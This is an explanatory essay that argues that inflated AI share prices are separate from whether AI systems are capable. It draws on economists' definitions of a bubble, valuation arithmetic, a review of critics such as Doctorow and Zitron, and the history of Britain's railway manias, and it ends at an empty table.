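# What a Financial Bubble Does and Does Not Show About Whether AI Works

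## What do people mean by a bubble, and what do they mean by a technology that works?

A financial bubble is a rise in an asset's price beyond what reasonable expectations of future profit justify, usually followed by a sharp fall. Shiller's Nobel lecture in economics, *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014), traces the word's popularity to the Mississippi Bubble, a European share craze that ended in 1720. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, investors and journalists have argued over whether the word fits artificial intelligence. Seven big American technology companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, accounted for 45% of the growth in value of all US shares between 2022 and 2025. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), a set of slides from New York University's business school, puts their combined value in August 2026 at $23.7 trillion.

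A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in the future. Whether the company's AI systems can do a given piece of work is a separate question, and much else has to happen before that work produces a profit. Many people who think AI share prices are too high nevertheless conclude that AI itself is oversold, which can seem like common sense after the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026.

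### Two definitions of a bubble

Most economists who define the term compare a price with a value. An asset's fundamental value is the value today of all the profits it can reasonably be expected to yield. "Today" matters because money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand. If investors want a return of *r* a year, a payment *d* that arrives in *s* years is worth *d*/(1+*r*)^*s* now, and the fundamental value *f* is the sum of all such payments:

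*f* = *d*₁/(1+*r*) + *d*₂/(1+*r*)² + *d*₃/(1+*r*)³ + …

On this definition, a bubble exists when the price is above *f*. In *Bubbles*, a dictionary entry for economists, Brunnermeier (2008) adds that buyers pay this much because they expect to resell at a still higher price. Suppose a share worth $100 sells for $120 to investors who want the 10% a year they could earn elsewhere. The extra $20 brings in no profits, so to give them that return it has to grow to $22 next year and $24.20 the year after, which can only happen if later buyers pay more.

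Historians tend to start from the path of the price instead. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, call any rise followed by a sharp decline a boom and bust, and reserve "bubble" for those in which investors were fooled. As evidence that investors were fooled, they accept either an influx of buyers without the tools or experience to judge a price, or proof that investors relied on particularly foolish arguments. If reasonable beliefs supported the high price, investors made a sensible bet that went badly.

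Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading American radio company of the 1920s, show how hard it is to identify a bubble. They cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at their peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. The buyers of 1929 may have been foolish, or they may have overestimated the company's future income. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that both look the same in hindsight. The early telephone is a harder case. In 1879 investors would pay only $50 for National Bell shares with a face value of $100. Then the company settled its dispute with Western Union, the dominant telegraph operator, and within months the last shares of the issue sold for $600. That may have been a frenzy, or a fair reward for removing the company's most dangerous rival, and Goldfarb and Kirsch say they cannot tell which from their sources. Radio and the telephone both worked, but neither definition of a bubble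 depends on whether the technology works.

Shiller instead defines a bubble psychologically, as a situation in which news of rising prices spreads enthusiasm from person to person, along with stories that seem to justify the rise. He also says that economists have no widely accepted definition, and suspects that this causes some of their disagreement over whether bubbles exist. The survey *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) documents that writers keep claiming most economists agree on one definition, even though the definitions in use vary a great deal.

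### Why some economists doubt that anyone can spot one

Fundamental value depends on future profits. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, acknowledges that it is often difficult or even impossible to work out. Benartzi and Puntoni, business-school professors who have written on whether AI is a bubble, give an example. An AI company that will produce $100 of value in five years is worth about $62 today if investors discount the future at 10% a year. If the company will instead produce $50 in ten years, and investors discount at 20%, it is worth about $8. Reasonable people could hold either set of assumptions.

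Eugene Fama, who shared the Nobel prize with Shiller, is more doubtful. He defines a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable fall, and holds that nobody has shown the fall to be predictable. In a filmed conversation for Chicago Booth Review in 2016, the behavioural economist Richard Thaler showed him a chart of American house prices. They had long stayed near 20 times annual rents, then climbed from about 2000 and later dropped. Fama replied that if the chart ran on a few more years, prices would be back at the peak. Thaler conceded that such data can never settle the question. His better example was an investment fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which owned nothing in Cuba. Its shares usually sold for 10 to 15% less than the value of its assets, but jumped to a 70% premium on the day President Obama announced warmer relations with Cuba. Anyone could see the mistake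 by looking up the value of the fund's assets, which nobody can do for an AI company.

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tested Fama's claim. It searched US data from 1928 onwards and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the rest of the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices then fell by 40% or more within two years. Many of the others kept rising, so average returns after a run-up were unremarkable, as Fama had said. But the odds of a crash rose with the size of the run-up, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150. A steep rise is therefore a warning to shareholders but a poor guide to timing, since prices in the cases that crashed peaked on average six months after the industry first met the criteria. Forty cases is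 a small sample, and several belong to the same episode. Sales growth did not help distinguish the US booms that crashed from those that did not.

### What it means to say that AI works

In this report, "works" refers to capability, which is what an AI system can do on defined tasks, as measured by tests that do not rely on the seller's claims. The capability trend is the rate at which capability changes.

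The basic instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers or faulty programs that a system must repair so that they pass a check. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare. But once the best systems solve nearly every task, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. A score also means little if the system learned from material that contained the answers.

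METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure, the time horizon. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to complete each one. They then run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer for humans. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system may need only minutes. If an employer needs work that is right nine times in ten, the relevant horizon is shorter. The estimate becomes unreliable for systems that succeed on nearly every task in the collection.

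The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch fits a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability together, which puts old and new models on one scale. Averaging the results would be unfair because different models have taken different tests, and some tests are much harder than others. The units have no inherent meaning, so a score is useful only when compared with other scores.

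All these measures leave out a lot of ordinary work, particularly work with vague instructions or no clear standard for success. A high score is good evidence that a system can do tasks like those in the test, but weaker evidence that an office can use it.

### Four ways to call AI overhyped

The complaint that AI is overhyped can mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

Saying that AI does not work can mean that the systems cannot do the tasks. This is a claim about capability, which people can check by testing the systems.

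It can also mean that the systems can do the tasks but few customers gain. Benartzi and Puntoni compare two studies that seem to disagree about this. In a survey of about 800 executives, which Puntoni helped to run, roughly 75% said that generative AI had already improved productivity or decisions or had streamlined tasks. A study from MIT counted only effects on a firm's profit and loss, and found success at 5% of firms. The results differ largely because the studies measured success differently. Both figures depend on what managers report, and neither tests the systems themselves, because a firm can have a capable tool and still not profit from it if it hasn't reorganised its work.

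Some critics accept that customers benefit from AI but doubt that sellers will earn much. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The next bubble to pop* points to capable Chinese models, improving open-source systems, and efforts to run AI on phones rather than in data centres. Such competition lowers prices for users and can reduce sellers' profit margins. This doubt may matter most to financial analysts. The central question in CFA Institute's *Repricing the AI Narrative* (2026) is whether AI will support lasting profits, rather than whether it will change how businesses operate.

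Finally, a company may earn well and its shares may still be overpriced. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* includes a calculation of the revenue that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would need to justify a rumoured stock-market value of $2 trillion. Assuming a generous 30% margin after tax and a 10% cost of capital, that is close to $1.2 trillion if the AI market takes ten years to mature, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. A company could build excellent systems, sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of them every year, and still fall short of that revenue.

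### From capability to share price

These claims sit at different points along one chain. A capable system has to be useful to somebody, which depends on its reliability and cost, and on whether the customer can fit it into the work. Useful systems have to bring in revenue. Some of the revenue has to remain as profit after costs. A particular firm has to win its share of the market. Then investors decide what to pay for the firm's expected profits. Roughly:

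value of a firm = revenue of the whole market × the firm's share × profit margin × price investors pay per dollar of profit

If investors expect a hypothetical firm to earn $500 billion in revenue at a 30% margin, they expect $150 billion in profit, and at 20 times profit the firm is worth $3 trillion. If competition then cuts the margin to 10%, profit falls to $50 billion and the firm is worth $1 trillion. It has lost two-thirds of its value, even though its revenue and the capability of its technology haven't changed. Customers may even be better off if the firm now has to do more work for the same $500 billion.

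The multiple of 20 can also change. If a firm pays out all its profit, and that profit grows at a steady rate *g* forever, the standard formula for the multiple is 1/(*r* − *g*), where *r* is the annual return investors want. Investors who want 10% a year and expect 5% growth will pay 20 times profit. If they start to want 11%, perhaps because interest rates have risen, they will pay only about 16.7 times profit, and the $3 trillion firm will be worth $2.5 trillion.

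*The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) argues that a big market attracts founders and investors who are each overconfident about winning it, so the firms become overpriced as a group. If investors price five firms as though each will take 40% of the market, they have paid for 200% of it. Even if the market becomes as large as they hoped, most of them will still lose money. Two of the paper's examples are e-commerce and online advertising, neither of which failed as a technology.

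### Price bubbles and earnings bubbles

Investors often judge whether shares are expensive by the price-earnings ratio, which is a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. In a price bubble, prices rise faster than profits, so the ratio rises. Kiplinger's *Are We in an AI Earnings Bubble?*, an opinion piece by the financial adviser Kevin Webb, gives the dot-com boom as the standard example. In an earnings bubble, the profits themselves are temporarily inflated, so the ratio can look modest until profits and prices fall together.

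If investors had paid 60 times the invented firm's $150 billion profit, or $9 trillion, and later paid only 20 times profit, that would have been a price bubble. If they paid 20 times profit throughout, but the 30% margin was never going to last, it was an earnings bubble. Someone who watched only the ratio of price to profit would have missed the earnings bubble, because the ratio was 20 both before and after the fall.

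Webb gives three reasons to suspect that AI profits are inflated. Chipmakers' earnings depend on the spending of a few large cloud companies, which by his account now spend more cash than they bring in and may have to cut back. Critics also accuse the cloud companies of spreading the cost of equipment over too many years. Spreading the cost of $60 billion of servers over six years instead of three lowers the annual expense from $20 billion to $10 billion, which raises reported annual profit by $10 billion in the early years without bringing in more cash. Nvidia responds that its customers' schedules of four to six years reflect how long the chips last. Webb also worries about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. He cites Nvidia's investment in the cloud provider Nebius.

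The kind of bubble an observer sees in AI depends partly on which ratio they use. John Higgins, chief markets economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, uses ordinary price-earnings ratios. He said in March 2026 that the ratio for big technology companies had fallen since about October 2025, so by this measure the bubble had arguably already burst (Rogelberg, 2026, *One AI bubble has already burst*). Lily Fang, a finance professor writing for INSEAD Knowledge, uses the Shiller ratio, which divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. She put it at 40 for large American companies, compared with 45 at the 1999 peak. A ten-year average gives little weight to a recent surge in profits, so the Shiller ratio would be high whether or not the surge lasts.

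Higgins was concerned that the surge might not last. He told Rogelberg that demand for AI could disappoint, but he saw a greater risk in a weak economy, which could reduce AI companies' earnings even if demand for AI held up.

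## How does the argument run from inflated prices to weak technology?

Higgins and Webb doubt that AI companies' profits will last. Some critics go further and treat the companies' finances as a sign that the technology itself is weak. Hardly anyone makes that argument explicitly, so a reader has to look for it in texts that mix financial and technical complaints. Two of the most prominent critics are Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology activist, and Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and runs a public relations firm.

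### Doctorow's argument and Pellon's reply

Doctorow set out his view in a Guardian essay, "AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage". In January 2026, Michelle Pellon published a reply on her website that breaks his argument into five premises.

Three of the premises are about markets. Big technology companies owe much of their value to expected growth, but a company like Google, with 90% of the search market, has little room left to grow. When investors see growth slowing, the shares fall, as Facebook's did in early 2022, when the company lost $240 billion in value. So the companies keep promoting something new, formerly cryptocurrency or the metaverse and now AI. The other two premises are about the products. Doctorow predicts that AI won't replace workers but will turn them into "reverse centaurs", people who catch an unreliable machine's errors and take the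 blame for those they miss. He also regards AI art as a demonstration for investors rather than a real business. Pellon interprets Doctorow as concluding that AI's capabilities are "largely illusory".

She finds Doctorow's account of the market persuasive, but objects that nothing in it bears on whether the systems work and that he never connects the two. She asks readers to imagine that AI had developed slowly, with modest investment and boring press coverage. The systems would pass and fail the same tests, so we should reach the same view of what they can do.

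That is a good objection to the inference, but it may not be fair to Doctorow. Pellon reports that Doctorow also criticizes AI systems for recommending software libraries that don't exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. This criticism is about what the systems do, so it would count against them whatever the share price. Pellon accepts that the problem is real but replies that it shows a need for safeguards rather than a general failure.

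Doctorow's other example is radiology. He expects hospitals to fire nine out of ten radiologists and make the last one take the blame for the machine's mistakes. Pellon cites a 2020 study in which an AI system that read mammograms produced 5.7% fewer false alarms and missed 9.4% fewer cancers. This answers a doubt about capability but not the complaint about staffing, since a hospital can buy an accurate system and still overload the one radiologist it keeps.

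Elsewhere, Doctorow himself separates the questions. The abstract of his December 2025 talk, the University of Washington's *The Reverse-Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), claims that AI can't do your job and that a salesman can convince your boss that it can. He tells critics to distinguish between the two claims. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) cited the AI billboards on the roads around San Francisco and business plans that mentioned AI without using any as evidence of a bubble. He then divided technology bubbles into those that leave something behind and those that don't, a distinction that would be pointless if a bubble proved the technology worthless. In Jacobin's interview *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), he said that what a machine does matters far less than who it does it for and who it does it to.

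Doctorow seems to argue separately that the technology is weak, and to use the bubble to explain why companies would exaggerate what it can do. He stretches the technical evidence too far. Invented libraries are a reason to check AI-written code, but they don't show that AI can't do jobs in general. Pellon thinks "AI can't do your job" and "AI can do your job" are equally wrong, because the systems match people on some tasks and fall short on others.

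### Zitron's case against the product

Zitron criticizes both AI's finances and the technology itself. In *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, Tsai (2026) quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who identifies AI's economic case and its usefulness as the two main themes of Zitron's work and says Zitron rejects both. In November 2026, Zitron restated his thesis that AI's financial returns and capabilities "have been and are overstated", and wrote that the bubble had yet to burst (*Bursting Bubbles*, 2026).

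Zitron's technical case concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *I Will Never Respect A Website*, an essay from about spring 2026, he argues that these models will always hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact, and that their answers vary from one attempt to the next. When one model passes work to another, he says, a small mistake can grow into a flaw that breaks the whole job. He adds that benchmark scores are a weak guide to success in real work. None of these claims depends on share prices. Zitron grants that the models are useful for writing code. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), he also allows that they can speed up small tasks, and describes using one to repair his son's Minecraft add-on, which took half an hour and sort of worked.

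Zitron's standard of reliability is harder to defend. He dismisses a tool from Anthropic that scored 55.3% on a test of financial tasks, because he won't tolerate a machine that is "55% good" at something. Whether 55% is good enough depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person *h* minutes, the system gets it right with probability *p*, and checking takes *c* minutes and catches every error. Someone who uses the system spends *c* minutes checking and, if it failed, another *h* minutes doing the task by hand. The average time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*, so the system saves time whenever *c* is less than *ph*. For a two-hour task and a 55% success rate, checking must take less than 66 minutes. If it takes 15 minutes, the system saves 51 minutes on average. If it takes 90, the system adds 24. Zitron's objection therefore holds only for tasks where a quick test won't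 expose the errors.

Zitron's claims about the capability trend have also fared badly. The programmer Dan Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, quotes him as saying in December 2024 that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before. Zitron's reason in 2024 was that hallucination rates would not improve. Luu answers that developers found ways around the problem, such as having a system run its code repeatedly until the code passes its tests, which lets it correct many errors before anyone sees them. Zitron also misjudged demand. He ridiculed Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot, which later reached 750 million. Luu is a hostile reviewer who used ChatGPT to find the predictions, and he expects his own post to contain errors. But he doesn't promote benchmarks,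 and he thinks METR's measure of progress is meaningless.

Zitron mostly reasons from the technology to the finances. He writes that AI companies are unsustainable because their products are unreliable and cost so much to run. That is a reasonable argument, because it's hard to make money from a product that customers can't trust. But a reader can't reverse it and conclude from a company's losses that its product is unreliable. The company may instead have set its prices too low or built too many data centres.

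When a critic raises many doubts at once, evidence for one can look like evidence for the rest, so a reader can easily slip from the claim that prices are inflated to the claim that the technology is weak. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's list of Zitron's doubts, which include whether AI has any uses, whether those uses have economic value, whether the reported revenue is real, and whether the market could support all the planned data centres. Piper complains that readers can't sort so many doubts by plausibility.

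*Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too* (2025), by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech), makes a different technical argument. It describes two Apple studies, from October 2024 and June 2025, which argued that what looks like reasoning in language models is statistical pattern matching. If that is right, the models should do badly on problems unlike those they were trained on, a prediction anyone can test without looking at a company's accounts.

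### The missing premises

Setting aside independent technical arguments, there are several versions of the argument that inflated prices show AI technology is weak. Each needs a premise that the people who make it rarely state.

The simplest version is that prices are inflated, so the product must be fake. This would follow if bubbles formed only around technologies that don't work, but they also formed around railways and the internet. A more careful critic could say that a bubble makes failure more likely. In terms of odds:

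odds of failure, given a bubble = odds of failure beforehand × (share of failing technologies that have bubbles ÷ share of working technologies that have bubbles)

Suppose someone starts with even odds that AI works. If bubbles form around 30% of failing technologies and 30% of working ones, a bubble is no evidence either way and the odds stay even. If they form around 60% of failing technologies and 30% of working ones, the odds become two to one that AI fails. If those percentages are reversed, the odds become two to one that it works. The missing premise is therefore a claim about how often bubbles form around each kind of technology, which nobody can learn from the price of AI shares.

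Other critics argue that companies need hype, so their claims must be false. *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (Random Lengths News, 2026) notes that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, projects $115 billion of debt by 2029. Repaying it depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-like abilities in every area, and the article gives this as one reason to doubt the company's promises. The argument assumes that whatever a company needs investors to believe is untrue, but a company with an excellent product also needs investors to believe in it. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to disregard the company's word and look for outside tests, which could support or contradict its claims. The article also offers some direct evidence of weak technology, including an AI search tool that confirmed a con artist's claim to play for the San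 Francisco 49ers because he had spread it across the internet.

Motives are particularly unhelpful as evidence when people can interpret them in opposite ways. AI developers have warned that their own systems are dangerous. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, some people take these warnings as proof that the danger is real, while others suspect the companies of looking for an excuse to cut their enormous spending. The article is sceptical of predictions of catastrophe but still calls language models powerful tools, partly because of what AI agents did when they broke into the software company Hugging Face.

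Zitron sometimes treats hype as a sign that a technology is weak. In *I Will Never Respect A Website*, he says that people don't describe truly useful technology in vague or exaggerated terms, and contrasts talk of AI "agents" with an early iPhone review that listed specific good and bad points. Yet he also mentions that the actor Stephen Fry called the iPad a "magical object" in 2010, and excuses it because Fry could explain what he liked. So the useful test is whether someone can name a task that the product does well. *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) gives stronger evidence because it describes how a product performed. A laundry-folding robot that LG showed at a trade fair was extremely slow and sometimes failed.

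A third argument starts from the industry's missing profits. The Blaze's *Top lab's financial data shows the AI bubble is about to pop* (2026) treats the industry's failure to reach AGI, stop hallucinations and make a profit as a single failure. Inferring a poor product from missing profits assumes that profits measure what the product can do, but they also depend on what the seller charges and spends. According to Zitron, Anthropic let customers on subscriptions of $100 and $200 a month use thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A company with such prices can lose money on people who love the product. Those prices also make heavy use weaker evidence of the product's value, because customers may want much less of it at full price.

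A crash would prove the sceptics right about prices, but extending that verdict to the technology assumes that prices fell because investors learned that AI can't do the tasks. During the sell-off in November 2026, Zitron told the television channel CNBC that the AI boom had "not much under it", which sounds like a remark about the technology, but he gave financial reasons. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ed Zitron Calls Anthropic IPO ‘Exit Liquidity’*, he said that 40% to 50% of the demand for AI computing would disappear without OpenAI, and that 1% of customers provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If either company runs out of money, that will support his view of the financing, but it won't settle whether hallucinations make the models useless. Prices can also fall when people worry that AI is too capable. The Random Lengths article, from 1 October, describes shares falling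 amid warnings that AI was becoming dangerously capable.

Luu comes across people who defend Zitron by saying he isn't wrong, just early. That defence can work for a forecast that prices will fall, which may come true late, but not for a claim that models failed to improve between two dates that have already passed.

### "I use it every day, so it is not a bubble"

People who like AI make the same mistake in reverse. They find the tools useful, or see a new model do something remarkable, and conclude that AI companies' shares can't be overpriced.

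Users' experience is evidence about capability. Zitron quotes Alex Heath, a technology reporter who dictates his ideas to Claude, has it write a first draft, and says he now spends 30% to 40% less time writing. Zitron doubts that the process saves time, but even if Heath is right, the value of Anthropic's shares depends on how much he pays, what it costs to serve him, and whether a competitor could offer him the same thing for less. Suppose the time he saves is worth $400 a month to him, his subscription costs $20, and the computing he uses costs $50. He gains $380 a month and the company loses $30. If he doubles his use at the same flat price, the company loses $80, so his heavier use hurts shareholders, at least until the price goes up or computing gets cheaper.

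Miessler (2025), in *No, AI Is Not a Bubble*, argues from a definition of a bubble as "a false belief with tons of investment that will soon be proven wrong". He says the false belief in the dot-com bubble was that any struggling business would get rich by going online, while the belief that the internet would be important was true. He then asks which belief about AI is supposed to be false. He thinks AI will change how business is done, displace tens or hundreds of millions of office workers within three to ten years, and force people to rethink the idea of work, so he concludes that AI is not a bubble.

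All three could be true and the shares could still be too expensive. AI might displace a hundred million workers while competition between suppliers passes most of the savings to employers. Miessler expects many investors to lose money, and predicts "a bloodbath" of premature and ill-advised investments. An economist could call that a bubble, which means much of his dispute with people who use the word is about vocabulary. A week after publication, he added a note acknowledging a good objection, that he had made up his own definition of a word others already used differently, but he still thought his version would lead to clearer conversations. His advice to specify which claim is under discussion is sound, but his definition makes that advice harder to follow, because it leaves no word for cases where investors believe something true and still pay too much.

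Pellon makes a related mistake in her own essay. Part of her evidence of what AI can do is that American business investment in computing equipment and software rose from $701 billion in 2019 to $942 billion in 2023. She comments that businesses invest because they expect productive returns. But everyone who buys into a bubble also expects returns, so a surge of investment can't show that AI is strong any more than a bubble can show that it is weak.

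Even careful commentators can overlook the possibility that a useful technology is a bad investment. The introduction to the podcast debate *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025) offers two possibilities: investors bet right and may bring about technological breakthroughs, or they bet wrong and could crash the stock market. It leaves out a third possibility, that the breakthroughs arrive and the market crashes anyway.

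Some writers explicitly hold both views. Pellon wrote in January 2026 that AI "likely exhibits both bubble characteristics and measurable capabilities on specific tasks". In The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, Piper tells readers who hear that AI is a bubble to think of the late 1990s, when the internet "was going to be a big deal" and the valuations of particular companies also soared. Even Zitron, who doesn't think AI is important, grants that the two views are compatible. The Blaze quoted him in October 2026 as saying that "there is a point at which this debt is unsustainable against the potential return", however highly someone rates the technology.

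He is less patient with people who say that AI is obviously a bubble but that there will be winners. In *Bursting Bubbles* he complains that they never explain who will win, or how. The complaint is fair, because calling AI "important and overpriced" can be a way to avoid any claim that might turn out wrong, unless the speaker names the tasks AI does well and the prices that are too high.

### The costs of a wrong diagnosis

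Pellon distinguishes three diagnoses, each calling for a different policy. If AI is mostly hype, governments can wait for the bubble to deflate and need few new rules. If its capabilities are real but uneven, governments should keep measuring them and adjust the rules as they learn more. If AI works but companies have bad incentives for how they use it, governments need binding regulation, clear liability and protection for workers. She then lists what happens when a government acts on the wrong diagnosis.

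| The government assumes that | In fact | Cost, according to Pellon |
|---|---|---|
| AI is mostly hype | Its capabilities are real, whether uneven or misused | Nobody has prepared, industry sets the rules, and policy becomes a reaction to crises |
| AI works and incentives are the problem | AI is mostly hype, or its capabilities are uneven | Heavy regulation of capabilities that never arrive, which favours established companies |
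| Capabilities are real but uneven | AI is mostly hype | Too much spending on precautions |
| Capabilities are real but uneven | AI works and incentives are the problem | Too weak a response to the harm |

Pellon doesn't estimate how serious or how likely any of these consequences are, so the table can't show which mistake is worst. She prefers the diagnosis that AI's capabilities are uneven, partly because of four studies of people at work. In one, customer service staff with AI resolved 14% more problems an hour. In another, programmers with AI finished a set task 55% faster. A trial with 758 consultants found that AI made their work faster and better on some tasks and worse on others, and that they couldn't easily tell in advance which tasks were which. The studies date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weaker evidence that capabilities are still as uneven now.

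Her table is about governments, but savers can lose money by making the opposite error. Someone who buys shares at the top of a bubble because the product is wonderful can lose most of what they invested, even if the product stays just as good.

Where AI can do harm, underestimating it because of a bubble may be more dangerous than overestimating it. Despite his doubts, Zitron agrees that language models are now a dangerous new tool for the average cybercriminal. A hospital that put off securing its computers because it expected the AI bubble to burst would still face those criminals after the crash.

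## What happened to railways when the railway manias collapsed?

Britain's railways are a common example of a bubble around a technology that worked. In *Technology Bubbles*, an article about AI, the economist Krugman (2025) describes the 1840s, at first without naming the decade, as a time when investors rushed into one promising technology and were right about its potential, but its shares still lost most of their value.

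Britain had three railway manias, and investors in the earliest one did well. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who has studied all three, uses "mania" for any episode of intense investor excitement in which money flows in and prices rise, however it ends. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) compares the three manias by the money investors paid to build railways, not by the stock-market value of the companies.

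| Mania | Capital invested | Share of one year's GDP | Share prices | Return to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830s | About £70 million by the end of 1843 | About 14% | Peaked in 1835–36, crashed, and recovered by the mid-1840s | Average dividends of 4.3% in 1843, rising to 7.3% in 1847 |
| 1840s | About £160 million | More than a quarter | Fell 64% between 1845 and 1849 | Average dividends of 1.83% in 1850 and 3.06% in 1858 |
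| 1860s | About £170 million | Close to 20% | Fell in 1866 and twice more in 1867 | Earnings on all railway capital of 4.01% in 1867 and 4.83% in 1872 |

Odlyzko's 2024 paper gives 15 to 20% of GDP for both of the later manias. That looks too low for the 1840s, because by his earlier figures GDP in those years never rose much above £600 million.

### The boom that paid in the end

Engineers first developed steam railways to haul coal slowly over short distances. When the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, the enormous demand for fast passenger travel surprised most people. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, points out that promoters used an untested forecasting method to extrapolate traffic from this single 30-mile line to long routes across the country.

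Railway investors bought shares in instalments. Someone who subscribed for a £50 share might put down £2, and the company would call for another £3 or £5 every few months. After the excitement of 1835 and 1836 faded, share prices fell, but the calls continued through several years of depression and financial panic. Some shareholders paid other people to take their shares. In January 1840, the stock market valued a group of major railways, excluding three large lines on the best routes, at £14.9 million. Investors had put £18.0 million into them. Anyone judging railways by their share prices at that point would have thought them a failure.

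Most of these lines were still under construction, and they earned money once they opened. A shareholder in the London and South Western Railway who paid every instalment and bought every new share offered had put in £95.50 by the end of 1843, nearly twice the £50 originally expected, and owned shares worth £172. A year later the dividend was 9.7% a year on the money invested, when government bonds paid about 3%. That line did better than most. Across 52 established railways, the average dividend in early 1843 was 4.3%, barely enough to justify the risk, but it rose steadily for the next four years.

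The sceptics had good arguments. The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill wrote in 1836 that it seemed absurd to think both the London and Southampton (the South Western's original name) and the Great Western could pay. By the end of 1843 both were paying very well. Critics were right to distrust the promoters' budgets, since most lines cost about twice the original estimate. But the traffic forecasts were remarkably accurate, partly by luck. Promoters expected most passengers to travel the whole line, whereas much of the demand came from people using the stations in between. This was one of several errors that cancelled out. The promoters had also promised dividends of 10 to 15%, so profits could fall far short and still satisfy investors.

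Odlyzko concludes that this was not a bubble in the economist's sense, because later profits justified the boom prices. In his view, the mistake was the fall in prices that followed. His conclusion depends somewhat on the date at which returns are measured, however. The share index that fell by 64% after 1845 tracked a small number of established lines, so an investor who bought in the 1830s and held until 1849 probably lost much of the gain.

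### How success misled the investors of the 1840s

In the autumn of 1845, when *The Times* was attacking the new mania, a defender of railways replied, with some justification, that the older companies had been "triumphant successes". Ten years earlier, sceptics had made the same complaints as *The Times* and been wrong. Campbell and Turner (2015) report in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* that between 1842 and 1846 the ten largest railways increased their receipts by 42% with only 25% more miles open, even though they cut their average fares.

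Investors came to expect profits of 10%, which a few of the best lines had achieved. In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. Companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, and Parliament authorised 805 more miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, but construction took years, so the heaviest spending came later. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), it reached £44 million in 1847, or 7.3% of GDP, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. By then many shareholders would have liked to stop, but they had already spent so much that finishing the lines for a small return seemed better than abandoning them for none.

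This time, promoters underestimated costs and overestimated revenue. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) finds that they promised new lines for about £20,000 a mile, with yearly revenue of £2,000 a mile. The lines cost 50 to 100% more than that, and their yearly revenue was mostly between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile.

The two errors compounded at the East Anglian Railway, which three small companies merged to form in 1847. Their promoters had told Parliament that the lines would cost £764,400 and make a profit of £58,506 a year, a return of 7.7%. They expected each mile to cost £8,786 and bring in £1,070 a year. The railway cost £18,342 a mile, and even in 1855 it took in only £687 a mile. If it kept 63% of its revenue as profit, as the promoters had planned, it made about £432 a mile that year, a return of 2.4%. Its ordinary shareholders had still not received a dividend.

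Investors in the 1840s overestimated early revenue partly because they misjudged where people wanted to go. Promoters justified branch lines as "feeders" that would send passengers on long journeys along the main line, but most traffic was local, so a branch through thinly populated country often brought in little. Investors also underestimated later growth, assuming that traffic on a new line would build up for a couple of years and then level off. In 1861 a railway newspaper reported that no old railway in the country had yet stopped growing, and said it couldn't explain why.

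Many critics at the time warned that spending £80 to £100 million a year on railways would ruin the rest of the economy. Supporters answered that Britain had managed to spend more than £100 million in a year fighting Napoleon. Odlyzko thinks the real problem was that there would not be enough traffic to produce the expected profits. In his view, reliable figures could have shown this, but the argument over spending distracted people from it.

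### The traffic and the dividends

The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. Originally priced at £50, they once rose to £120. By the end of 1849 they had fallen to £20, and she doubted they would pay any dividend that half-year.

Meanwhile, the railways were carrying more passengers and freight. The passenger and freight figures below come from *Transport* (Ville, 2004), a chapter in an economic history of Britain, except for the 1845 and 1855 passenger numbers. Those are rounder figures from the history website The Peel Web. All other figures come from Odlyzko's papers. Dividends are averages for ordinary shares, and those for 1843 and 1847 cover only the 52 established lines.

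| Year | Miles open | Passengers (millions) | Freight (million tons) | Revenue (£ million) | Capital invested (£ million) | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
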